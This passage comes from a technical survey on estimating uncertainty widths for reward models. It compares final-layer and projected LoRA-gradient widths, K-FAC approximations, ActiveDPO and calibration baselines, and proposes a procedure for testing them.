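$$\sqrt{\frac{\|g\|^2\|g'\|^2 + (g^\top g')^2}{d}} .$$

The number of weights does not appear in this formula. With $d = 8{,}192$ and gradients of length 1, the standard deviation is between 0.011 and 0.016. Among the 5 billion pairs in a set of 100,000 gradients, the largest error would be around 0.07 if most pairs are close to perpendicular. More generally, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a number of dimensions proportional to $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ preserves all distances among $n$ vectors to within a fraction $\varepsilon$.

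For 70 million LoRA weights, the projection matrix $P$ has $5.7\times10^{11}$ entries and would take up 2.3 TB, so programs generate it in pieces from a random seed. Projecting the full gradient would take 16 times as many multiplications as running a 500-token response through the network.

A two-sided projection avoids this. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum over tokens of $\delta_t x_t^\top$, where $x_t$ is the layer's input and $\delta_t$ is the derivative of the reward with respect to the layer's output. Projecting both vectors first gives

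$$P_{\text{out}}\,G\,P_{\text{in}}^\top = \sum_t (P_{\text{out}}\delta_t)(P_{\text{in}}x_t)^\top ,$$

so the program never forms $G$. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, describe how attribution methods moved in this direction. TRAK, introduced by Park and colleagues in 2023, flattens the whole gradient and projects it with one large matrix. The later method LoGRA uses two small matrices per layer.

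The two-sided version needs more dimensions for the same accuracy. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that the number of dimensions it needs grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error $\varepsilon$ takes 16 times as many dimensions instead of four times as many.

### How projection distorts the inverse

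Preserving inner products doesn't guarantee accurate widths, because the width depends on the inverse of the design matrix $F + \lambda I$, where $F$ is the sum of the outer products. Hu and colleagues prove that when $\lambda = 0$, projection preserves the influence scores only if it keeps every direction in the data distinct. The projection therefore needs at least as many output dimensions as $F$ has nonzero eigenvalues, often one per training example.

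With $\lambda > 0$, the requirement depends on the effective dimension

$$d_\lambda = \sum_i \frac{s_i}{s_i+\lambda},$$

where the $s_i$ are the eigenvalues of $F$. (This differs slightly from the $\tilde d$ in NeuralUCB's regret bound, but also counts the directions with substantial data.) If $d$ is at least a constant times $(d_\lambda + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, then with probability $1-\delta$ the error in the squared width is at most $\varepsilon\, g^\top F^{+}g$ for every $g$ in the span of the training gradients. $F^+$ is the inverse of $F$ on that span.

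This guarantee is strong only in directions with plenty of data. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$ and a gradient of length 1 along an eigenvector, an eigenvalue of 100 gives a squared width of 0.0099 and an error of at most 0.001. An eigenvalue of 0.01 gives a squared width of 0.99 and allows an error of up to 10.

When a gradient lies partly outside the span, there is a further error, which Hu and colleagues call leakage. They bound its effect on the score between such a gradient and a training gradient. Their bound doesn't cover a confidence width, which scores the new gradient against itself.

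A calculation shows what can happen. Spread $n$ comparisons evenly over $r$ perpendicular directions, with $t = n/r$ in each, gradient differences of length 1 and $\lambda = 1$. A new direction perpendicular to all of them has an exact width of 1. After a Gaussian projection to $d$ dimensions, its squared width $q$ is, for large matrices, approximately the positive solution of

$$t\,q^2 + \Big(1+\frac nd - t\Big)q = 1 ,$$

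while a familiar direction gets $q/(1+tq)$ instead of $1/(1+t)$. The table uses $n = 100{,}000$ and $d = 8{,}192$.

| Directions in the data | Familiar, exact width | Familiar, projected | New, exact width | New, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| 4,000 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 1.0 | 0.34 |
| 100,000 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 1.0 | 0.29 |

The projection compresses all the training directions into 8,192 dimensions, so a new direction that was perpendicular to them now overlaps with them. The widths shrink most for new directions. In the bottom row, the projected widths of new and familiar directions are nearly the same.

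The developer can detect this without computing full gradients by adding up the squared widths of the projected training comparisons and dividing by $d$. The squared width of a new direction is too small by about that fraction. In the 20,000 row the sum is about 7,260, so a new direction loses 89% of its squared width. If the fraction is large, the projection needs more dimensions. At 65,536 dimensions, the matrix takes up 17 GB.

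In experiments with 5,000 training images and small models, Hu and colleagues found that a projection dimension of 10 to 100 times the effective dimension was enough for attribution. By that rule, 8,192 dimensions are enough for an effective dimension of 80 to 800. They also warn against choosing $\lambda$ to minimise the projection error, because a larger $\lambda$ reduces that error even when it makes the scores less useful.

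### The kernel form and low-rank truncation

The kernel form gives the exact width without projection. For 100,000 comparisons, its matrix has $10^{10}$ entries and takes 40 GB. The gradients are the obstacle, because scoring a new response requires the inner product of its gradient with every training gradient difference. For each batch of responses, the program must read 28 TB of LoRA gradients or recompute them.

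The kernel form works well with few comparisons. For 500 labelled comparisons and 70 million LoRA weights, the gradients take up 140 GB and the kernel matrix 1 MB. Computing a new gradient's inner products with those 500 gradients takes about a sixteenth as many multiplications as a dense projection to 8,192 dimensions. A learner may therefore not need random projection early in labelling.

Li and colleagues use a different reduction, which keeps only the $r$ largest eigenvalues $s_i$ of $F$ and their eigenvectors $v_i$. Applied to the width, it gives

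$$g^\top M^{-1}g \;\approx\; \frac1\lambda\Big(\|g\|^2 - \sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{s_i}{s_i+\lambda}\,(v_i^\top g)^2\Big).$$

Each term in the sum subtracts the uncertainty that the data remove in one direction. Leaving out terms can only make the width too large, so this approximation is safer for a cautious learner than random projection. But it makes some familiar responses look new. A direction with 25 observations gets a width of 1.0 instead of 0.20 if its eigenvector isn't among those kept. Storing 256 eigenvectors for 70 million LoRA weights takes about 72 GB.

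### Kronecker-factored blocks

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) keeps all the weights but simplifies $Z$. It ignores correlations between layers, which leaves one block of $Z$ per weight matrix. It then replaces each block with the Kronecker product of two small matrices, the averages of $x_tx_t^\top$ and $\delta_t\delta_t^\top$, scaled by the number of tokens.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, the two factors have 16.8 million entries each, while the exact block has $2.8\times10^{14}$. With the layer sizes of Llama-2-7B, all the factors together take about 70 GB.

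The product is accurate if a layer's inputs are unrelated to the derivatives at its outputs. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the data contain 100 tokens. Sixty have $x = (1,0)$ and $\delta = (1,0)$, and the other 40 have $x = (0,1)$ and $\delta = (0,1)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the widths for three kinds of gradient are:

| Gradient of the new input | Tokens in the data | Exact width | K-FAC width |
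|---|---|---|---|
| First input to first output | 60 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Second input to second output | 40 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Second input to first output | 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

K-FAC gives the last gradient a smaller width than the second, although no token in the data resembles the last one. The data contain the second input and the first output, but never together, and K-FAC's factors don't capture which inputs and outputs occur together.

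Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) fixes the problem in this example. It uses the factors only to find directions, then measures how much data lies along each one. The approximation is still diagonal, but its coordinates fit the data better than individual weights do. For comparisons, the measurement should use gradient differences, as $Z_{\text{diff}}$ does.

Some evidence suggests that EK-FAC is accurate. Li and colleagues retrained GPT2-small, a 124-million-parameter language model, on random halves of its training data and checked how well each attribution method predicted the effect. EK-FAC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the measured effects, compared with 0.34 for their own projection method in its most accurate setting.

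EK-FAC took 20 hours to answer 487 queries in that test because it recomputed every training gradient. Computing a width avoids this step because it needs only the finished matrix and the new gradient. These methods can also run on larger models. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for attribution, ran K-FAC and EK-FAC on language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters using four H200 graphics cards, at 3.8 times the average speed of an earlier library.

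### A budget for 100,000 comparisons

The table compares a final-layer width with a width computed from LoRA gradients projected to 8,192 dimensions, for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The assumptions are four-byte numbers, 70 million LoRA weights, a dense projection and 500-token responses.

| | Final layer | Projected LoRA gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Features per response | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Inverse matrix | 67 MB | 268 MB |
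| Stored features for all comparisons | 1.6 GB | 3.3 GB |
| Passes to build the matrix | 200,000 forward | 200,000 forward and backward |
| Multiplications for the reward itself | 3.5 trillion | 3.5 trillion |
| Extra multiplications for the width | 17 million | 4.1 trillion |

Memory is no longer a serious obstacle. The developer can discard the stored features after adding them to the matrix, although keeping them makes it easier to check the widths later. The gradient width more than doubles the computation per response, while the final-layer width uses features that the forward pass has already produced. Most of the extra work is the backward pass, and the projection adds about 0.6 trillion multiplications. The backward pass also requires the layers' activations, which a system that only computes scores can discard as it goes.

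Training several models removes the need for the matrix. *Sample-Then-Optimize Batch Neural Thompson Sampling* (Dai, Shu and colleagues, 2022) does this to avoid both the huge inverse and the diagonal approximation. It uses the method of He and colleagues, training each network from new random weights so that it acts as one draw from the NTK posterior.

The spread of several such networks' predictions estimates the width, but with ten networks the estimated standard deviation still has an error of about 24%. A language model also can't restart from random weights without losing what it learned, so only the adapters could vary between networks. Ten networks would then need ten training runs and at least ten forward passes per response, which take more compute than one backward pass.

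### ActiveDPO

The method of Lin and colleagues, ActiveDPO, is the main example of gradient widths applied to preference data for language models. It uses the width to decide which comparisons to send to annotators. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats the model's own probabilities as a reward:

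$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x,$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model under training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its starting point. The last term cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt, so the gradient difference is $\beta\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big)$.

Each iteration has five steps:

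1. Take 1,000 prompts and generate three responses to each with the current model, which gives 3,000 possible comparisons.
2. Compute the LoRA gradients at rank 128, project them to 8,192 dimensions and scale them to length 1.
3. Select the comparison with the largest width, add its outer product to the design matrix, and repeat until there are 50.
4. Obtain labels for the 50 comparisons.
5. Train the model on them with DPO for four epochs.

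The design matrix contains no labels, so step 3 can update it before any annotator has answered. This stops the learner from selecting 50 near-copies of the same comparison. ActiveDPO also recomputes the gradients of earlier selections after each training round, so its matrix doesn't contain outdated gradients, as NeuralUCB's can.

Lin and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on summaries of Reddit posts and on long answers from the WebGPT dataset. They compared ActiveDPO with random selection and two published methods, APO and APLP. APO assumes that the reward is linear in features from a separate reward model. APLP uses a heuristic based on the difference between the two estimated rewards.

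Models trained on ActiveDPO's selections generally produced responses with higher average reward. In one setting the methods ended with about the same reward, and Lin and colleagues remark that larger models depend less on the selection method. APLP did well on Gemma but worse than random selection on Llama-2. When Lin and colleagues instead measured how often the trained model's responses beat the initial model's, ActiveDPO was generally ahead in the last few iterations.

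Public reward models supplied the labels, because new human labels at every iteration would have cost too much. The same reward models scored the trained language models on 100 prompts per task. The results therefore show that ActiveDPO learns a reward model's preferences, including any mistakes in them, from fewer labels.

APO is the closest thing to a final-layer baseline, but it differs from ActiveDPO in its responses as well as its features. Lin and colleagues followed APO's original design, which selects among old responses, while ActiveDPO generates new ones at each iteration. Part of ActiveDPO's advantage over APO could therefore come from the newer responses. The ablations varied the projection size and gradient scaling but didn't replace the gradients with last-layer features. The experiments support using gradient widths over random selection, but they don't show that the hidden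 layers helped.

Using fewer than 8,192 dimensions lowered performance, and using more did not improve it. This only weakly supports using 8,192 dimensions with a large dataset, because ActiveDPO's design matrix contains only the selected comparisons. At 50 comparisons per iteration, 20 iterations would span at most 1,000 directions. The earlier table shows little distortion when the data span 1,000 directions, but a lot when they span 20,000.

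Scaling the gradients to length 1 helped on WebGPT with Gemma-2B and made little difference on the Reddit summaries. The idea comes from LESS, a 2024 method by Xia and colleagues that also projects LoRA gradients, in its case to choose instruction-tuning data. Lin and colleagues cite its finding that longer texts have smaller gradients, so unscaled widths would favour short responses. But in discussing their own ablation, they say unscaled widths favour long responses. The scaling may still be useful, but these conflicting accounts leave the reason unclear.

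Scaling each gradient to the same length also changes what the width means. If two responses have gradients $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$, the reward difference depends on the first weight, but the scaled gradients are identical, so the width of their difference is zero. Scaled widths can still rank comparisons for labelling, but an error bar in units of reward requires unscaled gradients.

The theory behind ActiveDPO extends the bound for neural dueling bandits and assumes a very wide, fully connected network. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that part of the argument is unproven for transformers, the architecture language models use. The bound also assumes a penalty that keeps the weights near their starting values, but the experiments used the ordinary DPO loss. As with NeuralUCB, the formula motivates the selection rule but doesn't provide a valid error bar.

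*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) gives some reason for caution about the gains. It tests active selection in DPO with newer models under equal labelling budgets, and finds that random selection is hard to beat. The selection rule it tested is similar to APLP, so the result doesn't apply directly to gradient widths. But strong models may leave less for any selection method to improve.

### Measured costs at 7 and 70 billion parameters

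Lin and colleagues ran their experiments on a server with eight L40 graphics cards but don't report how long selection took. Li and colleagues report times for attribution, which, like calculating the width, requires computing and projecting one gradient per training example.

| Model | Training examples | Longest example | Hardware | Time for all gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 2.2 million | 1,024 tokens | One H200 | 68 hours |
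| Apertus-70B | 3.8 million | 512 tokens | Two H200s | 180 hours |

This works out at 0.11 seconds per example for the smaller model and 0.17 seconds for the larger one. At these rates, computing the gradients for 100,000 comparisons would take about 6 hours on one card for a 7-billion-parameter model and 9.5 hours on two cards for a 70-billion-parameter one. Projection size hardly affected the time. On OLMo-3-7B, the gradient stage took 67 to 70 hours in every setting, even though the largest projection had about 500 times as many dimensions as the smallest.

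LoGRA's attribution improved with more dimensions. On GPT2-small with 233,000 training examples, its correlation with the retraining results rose from 0.14 at about 83,000 projected dimensions to 0.21 at 330,000 and 0.31 at 1.3 million. Attribution is a different task from computing confidence widths, and LoGRA gives each layer its own projection matrix. But the gains continued far beyond ActiveDPO's 8,192 dimensions, as one would expect if large datasets fill many more directions.

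The storage figures in attribution papers overstate the storage needed to compute a confidence width. LoGRA stored about 1,600 GiB of projected gradients for OLMo-3-7B because attribution requires a score for every training example on each query. To compute a width, the program can add each projected gradient to the matrix and then delete it. For uses that require stored gradients, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) reports useful attribution with less than 16 KB per example, which is less than half the 32 KB that 8,192 four-byte numbers take up.

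Attribution software needs one change before it can produce a reward model's widths, because it normally computes the gradient of the training loss. For a comparison with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, that gradient is

$$-(1-p)\,\big(g(x,y_c)-g(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice. If $p = 0.95$, the outer product shrinks by a factor of 400, and the design matrix hardly registers the comparison. A confident model would then have large widths even on data it had seen many times. Using the reward difference as the output in place of the loss removes the factor.

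### Scoring once and scoring every sample

A developer who wants to choose comparisons for labelling or filter a dataset has to score each response only once. At the rate measured for OLMo-3-7B, computing the gradients for one of ActiveDPO's pools of 3,000 responses would take five to six minutes. Lin and colleagues argue that human labels cost far more than this computation, which is plausible for 50 careful judgements.

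Policy training produces new responses at every step. Computing the gradients for a million sampled responses would take about 31 hours of H200 time and would not reduce the number of labels needed. If the confidence width is measured relative to a reference response, the developer can compute that response's projected gradient once per prompt and store it in 33 KB.

Whether 31 hours is a lot depends on how long the rest of the run takes. Suppose the policy, reference model and reward model are all the same size. Generating a response and scoring it with the reference and reward models takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes, and a full policy update takes about three more. The backward pass for a LoRA gradient width adds one to these six, and the dense projection adds about a sixth of one, so total arithmetic rises by around 20%. The increase in running time could be quite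 different, because generating text one token at a time uses the hardware inefficiently. ActiveDPO and the attribution methods score fixed pools of text, so their results don't show how large that increase would be.

Computing the gradient width only for responses with a large final-layer width would skip responses with familiar last-layer features but an unfamiliar hidden-layer gradient. The two widths differ most on these responses.

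Best-of-N selection can skip some backward passes without changing the result. It sorts the responses by estimated reward and computes lower bounds from the top down, stopping once the next estimate is below the best lower bound so far. No remaining response can win at that point, because subtracting an error bar only lowers an estimate. If the top three estimates are 2.0, 1.8 and 1.1 and the first two error bars are 0.6 and 0.3, the first two lower bounds are 1.4 and 1.5. Since 1.1 is below 1.5, the search can stop after two backward passes, even if there were 16 responses.

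## Testing both widths on a given reward model

A developer who has enough compute for gradient widths still has to find out whether they improve on the final-layer width, because the difference between the two depends on the data and on how the network distributes scale across its layers. Outside the bandit literature, two studies each compare last-layer and all-layer uncertainty on the same networks, one with small regression networks and the other with fine-tuned language models.

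### Active learning on tabular data

In active learning, a program chooses which unlabelled inputs people should label next. Holzmüller, Zaverkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework and Benchmark for Deep Batch Active Learning for Regression*, compared the two kinds of features on 15 tabular datasets. They started each run with 256 labelled examples and added 16 batches of 256, retraining the network after every batch. They repeated each run 20 times with different data splits.

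The networks had two hidden layers of 512 units, so the last layer gave 513 features including the bias. A projection reduced the full gradient from more than 250,000 entries to 512, which made the two design matrices almost the same size. Each kind of feature was also rescaled to an average squared length of 1 on the training data, so neither started with larger widths.

The table shows the average logarithm of the test error for networks with ReLU units. Lower is better, and a drop of 0.05 means about 5% less error. Choosing examples at random gave −1.401.

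| How the program chose each batch | Last layer | Projected gradient | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest widths | −1.285 | −1.369 | 8% |
| Largest width, updated after each pick | −1.463 | −1.512 | 5% |
| Smallest remaining squared widths over all candidates | −1.541 | −1.584 | 4% |

Gradient features gave lower error than last-layer features under all three rules, by 5–6% when the researchers switched to smooth SiLU units. The choice of rule mattered more than the choice of features. With last-layer features, moving from the rule in the top row to the one in the bottom row cut the error by 23%. Selecting the examples with the largest widths did worse than random selection with both kinds of features, probably because a batch of 256 can then contain many near-copies of one example. Active-learning results are therefore an indirect measure of how good a width is.

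The last layers in this experiment were also unusually poor. Holzmüller and colleagues tuned the networks for random selection, and the ReLU networks had many units in the last hidden layer that never activated. To measure how many directions the features used, they divided the sum of the feature matrix's eigenvalues by the largest one. This ratio averaged 1.7 for the last layer and 5.5 for the projected gradient. With SiLU units, the averages were 2.3 and 4. A reward model built on a pretrained language model may well have a richer last layer, which would leave less for the gradient to add. The ratio is easy to compute from saved features, or from feature differences, which should be used with comparison data.

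Lisicki and colleagues also tested kernels of infinitely wide networks on the noisy wheel. Under the rule in the middle row, the infinite-width last-layer kernel scored −1.358, worse than random selection, and the infinite-width NTK did similarly badly in preliminary tests. On these datasets, using trained features mattered more than including the hidden layers.

### Laplace approximations in fine-tuned language models

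A Laplace approximation treats the trained weights as the centre of a Gaussian distribution whose covariance is the inverse of a design matrix $M$. After linearisation, the variance of a prediction is $g^\top M^{-1}g$, the squared width. The only change is that each training example's outer product is multiplied by a weight, which is small when the model predicts the label with high confidence. For a comparison in which the model gives one response a probability $p$ of winning, the weight is $p(1-p)$.

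Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) applied this to Llama-2-7B in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned the model with rank-8 LoRA on six question-answering tasks, which gave about 6 million adapter weights, and approximated the design matrix with K-FAC. One version used every adapter, and the other used only the adapter on the output layer. The output-layer version is close to a final-layer width, but it covers only a low-rank change to the output weights.

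Yang and colleagues' main measure was expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and gets 70% of them right, the gap is 20 points. The table gives this error in percentage points for five of the tasks. They chose $\lambda$ from the training data alone for the two middle columns and tuned it on separate validation data for the last two.

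| Task | Last layer, no validation data | All layers, no validation data | Last layer, validated | All layers, validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 22.8 | 2.1 | 11.6 | 7.8 |
| Winogrande-medium | 22.6 | 7.4 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 11.6 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 15.8 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| BoolQ | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

The all-layer version looks far better without validation data, but with it the gap shrinks to a few points, and the last-layer version has the lower error on three of the six tasks, including ARC-Challenge (5.6 against 7.5). The two halves of the table also differ in the amount of training data and the checkpoint, but much of the original gap probably came from error bars of the wrong size rather than the choice of layers. On Winogrande-medium, for example, the untuned last-layer version only lowered the model's calibration error from 23.0 to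 22.6.

The all-layer version kept a small advantage on another measure, the average negative log-probability of the right answer. With validated settings, its average was lower than the last-layer version's on all six tasks, by 0.01 to 0.08. It also beat temperature scaling on all six. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's output scores by one tuned number, however familiar the input is. The last-layer version beat temperature scaling on only two tasks, tied on two and lost on two. Any test of a width therefore needs a baseline that treats all inputs alike.

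Yang and colleagues also took the model trained on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and tested it on other subjects. On health questions the calibration error was 33.5 for the last layer and 17.9 for all layers, and on law questions it was 33.6 and 24.7. However, these figures use the $\lambda$ chosen without validation data, which had already made the last-layer error bars too small on OpenBookQA. We can't tell from them how well a last-layer width with a properly fitted radius would work on unfamiliar inputs.

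Later work adds little evidence. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) lists the last-layer version as a baseline, but its accuracy and calibration figures under distribution shift are identical to those of Yang and colleagues, so they are probably not an independent repeat. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for multi-modal language models, describes the version with all the adapter weights. On reward models, AdvPO uses a final-layer width and ActiveDPO uses a gradient width, but neither study computes both on one model, so a developer who wants to know how they compare has to run the comparison.

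### A procedure for one frozen reward model

The procedure below is a proposal that follows from these results, not a published protocol.

1. Freeze the reward model and run all its training comparisons through it. For each one, save the difference in $\phi$ and the difference in projected LoRA gradients, with $\phi$ appended to the gradient. Because all the features come from the final weights, none are stale.
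2. Rescale each kind of feature to an average squared length of 1 and build one difference matrix for each.
3. Take comparisons that the reward model has never seen and split them by prompt into a tuning set and a test set.
4. Collect a separate set of responses unlike the training data, such as responses from late in a policy-training run, or prompts on topics and in languages that the training data lack. Don't use this set for tuning.
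5. On the tuning set, choose $\lambda$ and fit a confidence radius separately for each width.
6. Compute the measures on the test set and on the unfamiliar set, and report them separately.

The error of a prediction is the distance between the predicted reward difference and a reference value. The reference can come from numerical ratings or from a larger reward model, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. The developer first has to put the prediction and the reference on the same scale, for instance with a linear fit on the tuning set. If the larger model makes the same mistakes as the smaller one, the test can't detect them.

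If each comparison has only one human choice, the developer can observe only whether the reward model ranked the two responses correctly. The model makes more mistakes when the responses are close in reward, however much data it has seen, so the test is whether the width helps predict mistakes after accounting for the size of the predicted reward difference.

To fit the radius, divide each error in the tuning set by its width. With $n$ comparisons and a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, the radius is the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest ratio. For 999 comparisons and 90% coverage, this is the 900th. If a new comparison comes from the same distribution as the tuning set, its error then falls inside the bar with a probability of at least 90%. This is conformal prediction, and it needs no assumption about the network. (Strictly, the comparisons used to choose $\lambda$ should be different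 ones.)

### What the measures show

The rank correlation between width and error shows whether wide cases tend to have large errors. Even with an ideal width, the correlation won't get close to 1, because each error is partly random. Suppose every error is Gaussian with a standard deviation exactly proportional to the width. If widths typically differ from the median by a factor of two, the correlation between the logarithms of width and error is 0.53. If they typically differ by a factor of 1.2, it is 0.16.

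Coverage is the share of errors that fall inside their bars. On the test set, both widths will cover about 90% because the radius is fitted to give that coverage, and so would a bar of constant length. Coverage among the narrowest and widest cases and the average length of the bars are more informative. Coverage on the unfamiliar set is the most informative, because the fitted radius has no guarantee there. The standard error of a 90% coverage is about one percentage point with 1,000 independent comparisons and about three with 100.

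Another measure is the reward model's accuracy after discarding the cases with the widest bounds, for example the widest half. This corresponds to ignoring those scores or sending them to a person. Both widths use the same frozen predictions, so any difference in accuracy comes from the widths. Discarding cases at random, or discarding those where the two scores are closest, gives a baseline.

Each of these measures evaluates one width at a time, but the gradient features include $\phi$, so a gradient width may predict errors only because of its last-layer part. To find out what the hidden layers add, one can fit a regression that predicts the logarithm of the error from the logarithm of the final-layer width, and a second regression that also uses the gradient width. The hidden layers add information if the second regression predicts better on prompts that were not used to fit either one.

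### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. Comparisons A to D resemble the training data and E to H do not.

| Comparison | Error | Final-layer width | Gradient width | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Yes |
| B | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.25 | Yes |
| C | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.45 | Yes |
| D | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Yes |
| E | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.70 | Yes |
| F | 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.90 | No |
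| G | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.60 | No |
| H | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.50 | Yes |

Comparisons A to D are the tuning set. With four comparisons and 80% coverage, the radius is the largest of the four ratios of error to width. This is 2.5 for the final layer (from B) and 1.43 for the gradient (from D). On the unfamiliar comparisons, the final-layer bars cover E and H but miss F and G. The gradient bars miss only G, where the bar is 0.86 and the error is 0.9.

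Over all eight comparisons, the rank correlation with error is 0.43 for the final-layer width and 0.71 for the gradient width. The reward model ranks six of the eight correctly, or 75%. If we discard the four comparisons with the largest final-layer widths, accuracy is still 75%, because F, which the model ranks incorrectly, remains. Discarding the four with the largest gradient widths instead raises accuracy to 100%.

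The gradient width also seems to add information. Comparisons A and F have nearly the same final-layer width, as do C and E, and D and H. In each pair, the one with the larger gradient width has the larger error.

The gradient width's advantage in rank correlation depends entirely on F, which has the largest error even though its last-layer features look familiar, as they would under feature collapse. Without F, the order reverses, and the rank correlation is 0.89 for the final layer and 0.57 for the gradient. In a real test, the developer should repeatedly resample the prompts with replacement and recompute the difference between the two correlations each time. If the sign of the difference keeps changing, the test has not shown which width ranks the errors better. The developer should resample whole prompts rather than individual comparisons, because comparisons that share a prompt tend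 to have similar errors.

### Signs of failure

Some problems can make a width look useful when it isn't, or hide the value of a good one.

- The width mostly tracks response length, which can affect the size of a gradient. Add the lengths of both responses to the regression. If the width then stops predicting errors, a word count would do the same job.
- The ranking changes with the random seed of the projection. At 8,192 dimensions, two seeds should put most cases in nearly the same order. If they don't, the projection may be too small for the number of directions in the data, or the widths may be too similar to rank.
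- The widths are nearly constant. A projection with too few dimensions can cause this, and so can a very large $\lambda$, which drowns out the data. The fitted radius then produces the right coverage on the test set, but the error bar carries almost no information about the individual response.
- The gain disappears at equal compute. Under the earlier budget for a 7-billion-parameter reward model, adding a gradient width makes scoring about 2.2 times as expensive. The final-layer method should be allowed to spend the same amount, for example on a second reward model or on scoring more responses.

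### Ensembles and calibrated intervals as baselines

A small ensemble is the right baseline when the developer can do several training runs, or suspects errors that small weight changes around one trained network can't reveal. In the experiments of Holzmüller and colleagues, the summed last-layer kernels of three networks nearly matched one network's gradient kernel with ReLU units (−1.583 against −1.585, under a variant of the rule in the bottom row). With SiLU units the ensemble fell short, at −1.541 against −1.588. Three forward passes take about as much arithmetic as one forward pass and one full backward pass, so the gradient didn't save much compute in scoring, though the ensemble needed three training runs.

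Plain ensembles did less well in the language-model study, where three separately fine-tuned LoRA models had a calibration error of 24.7 points on Winogrande-small, against 2.1 for the all-layer Laplace approximation. Averaging the three models' predictions leaves no multiplier to tune, so a fair comparison would use the spread of the predictions as a width and fit a radius to it too. That spread is a noisy estimate in a small ensemble. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of a variance estimated from five members at about 71%.

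When the training data contain numerical ratings and the reward model will score similar responses, a calibrated interval is a stronger baseline. UARM, the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trains the reward model to output a set of quantiles of the rating instead of one score, and uses the median as the reward. The quantiles divide the possible ratings into small intervals of equal estimated probability. For each response in a held-out fifth of the training data, UARM finds the smallest k for which the narrowest block of k neighbouring intervals contains the true rating. It then picks a k that covers 90% of these ratings and uses the narrowest block of k intervals as the error bar for each new response.

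On three datasets, UARM had the lowest squared error when each method was scored on the half of the responses with its lowest estimated uncertainty. On HelpSteer, this error was 0.387 for UARM, 0.433 for a deep ensemble and 0.611 for a random half. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 0.383, 0.473 and 1.481. The methods differed in their predictions as well as their error bars, so part of the gain may come from better predictions. The paper lists a Bayesian last-layer method as a baseline but reports no result for it, and it doesn't test gradient features, so it doesn't show how UARM compares with either width.

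Unlike a confidence width, UARM's interval stays wide when ratings of similar responses vary, even if the data contain thousands of such responses. For a response unlike any in the data, nothing in the training forces the interval to be wide. The coverage guarantee assumes that new responses come from the same distribution as the calibration set, and the paper acknowledges that policy training may break this assumption. The reported experiments are all offline, although the abstract claims that UARM reduces reward hacking. UARM is a natural baseline on the test set, and the unfamiliar set would show how far it can be trusted during policy training.

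The developer should also give the unfamiliar set the most weight when choosing between the two widths. The gradient width is worth its extra computation if it covers more of the errors on that set without making the bars much longer on familiar responses, and if it still predicts errors after controlling for the final-layer width and response length. The final-layer width is enough if resampling shows no clear difference between the two, or if the gradient width helps only on unfamiliar responses and the reward model will score a fixed pool of familiar ones. If neither width beats a bar of constant length on either set, the developer should use the ensemble or the calibrated interval, provided it passes the same test.
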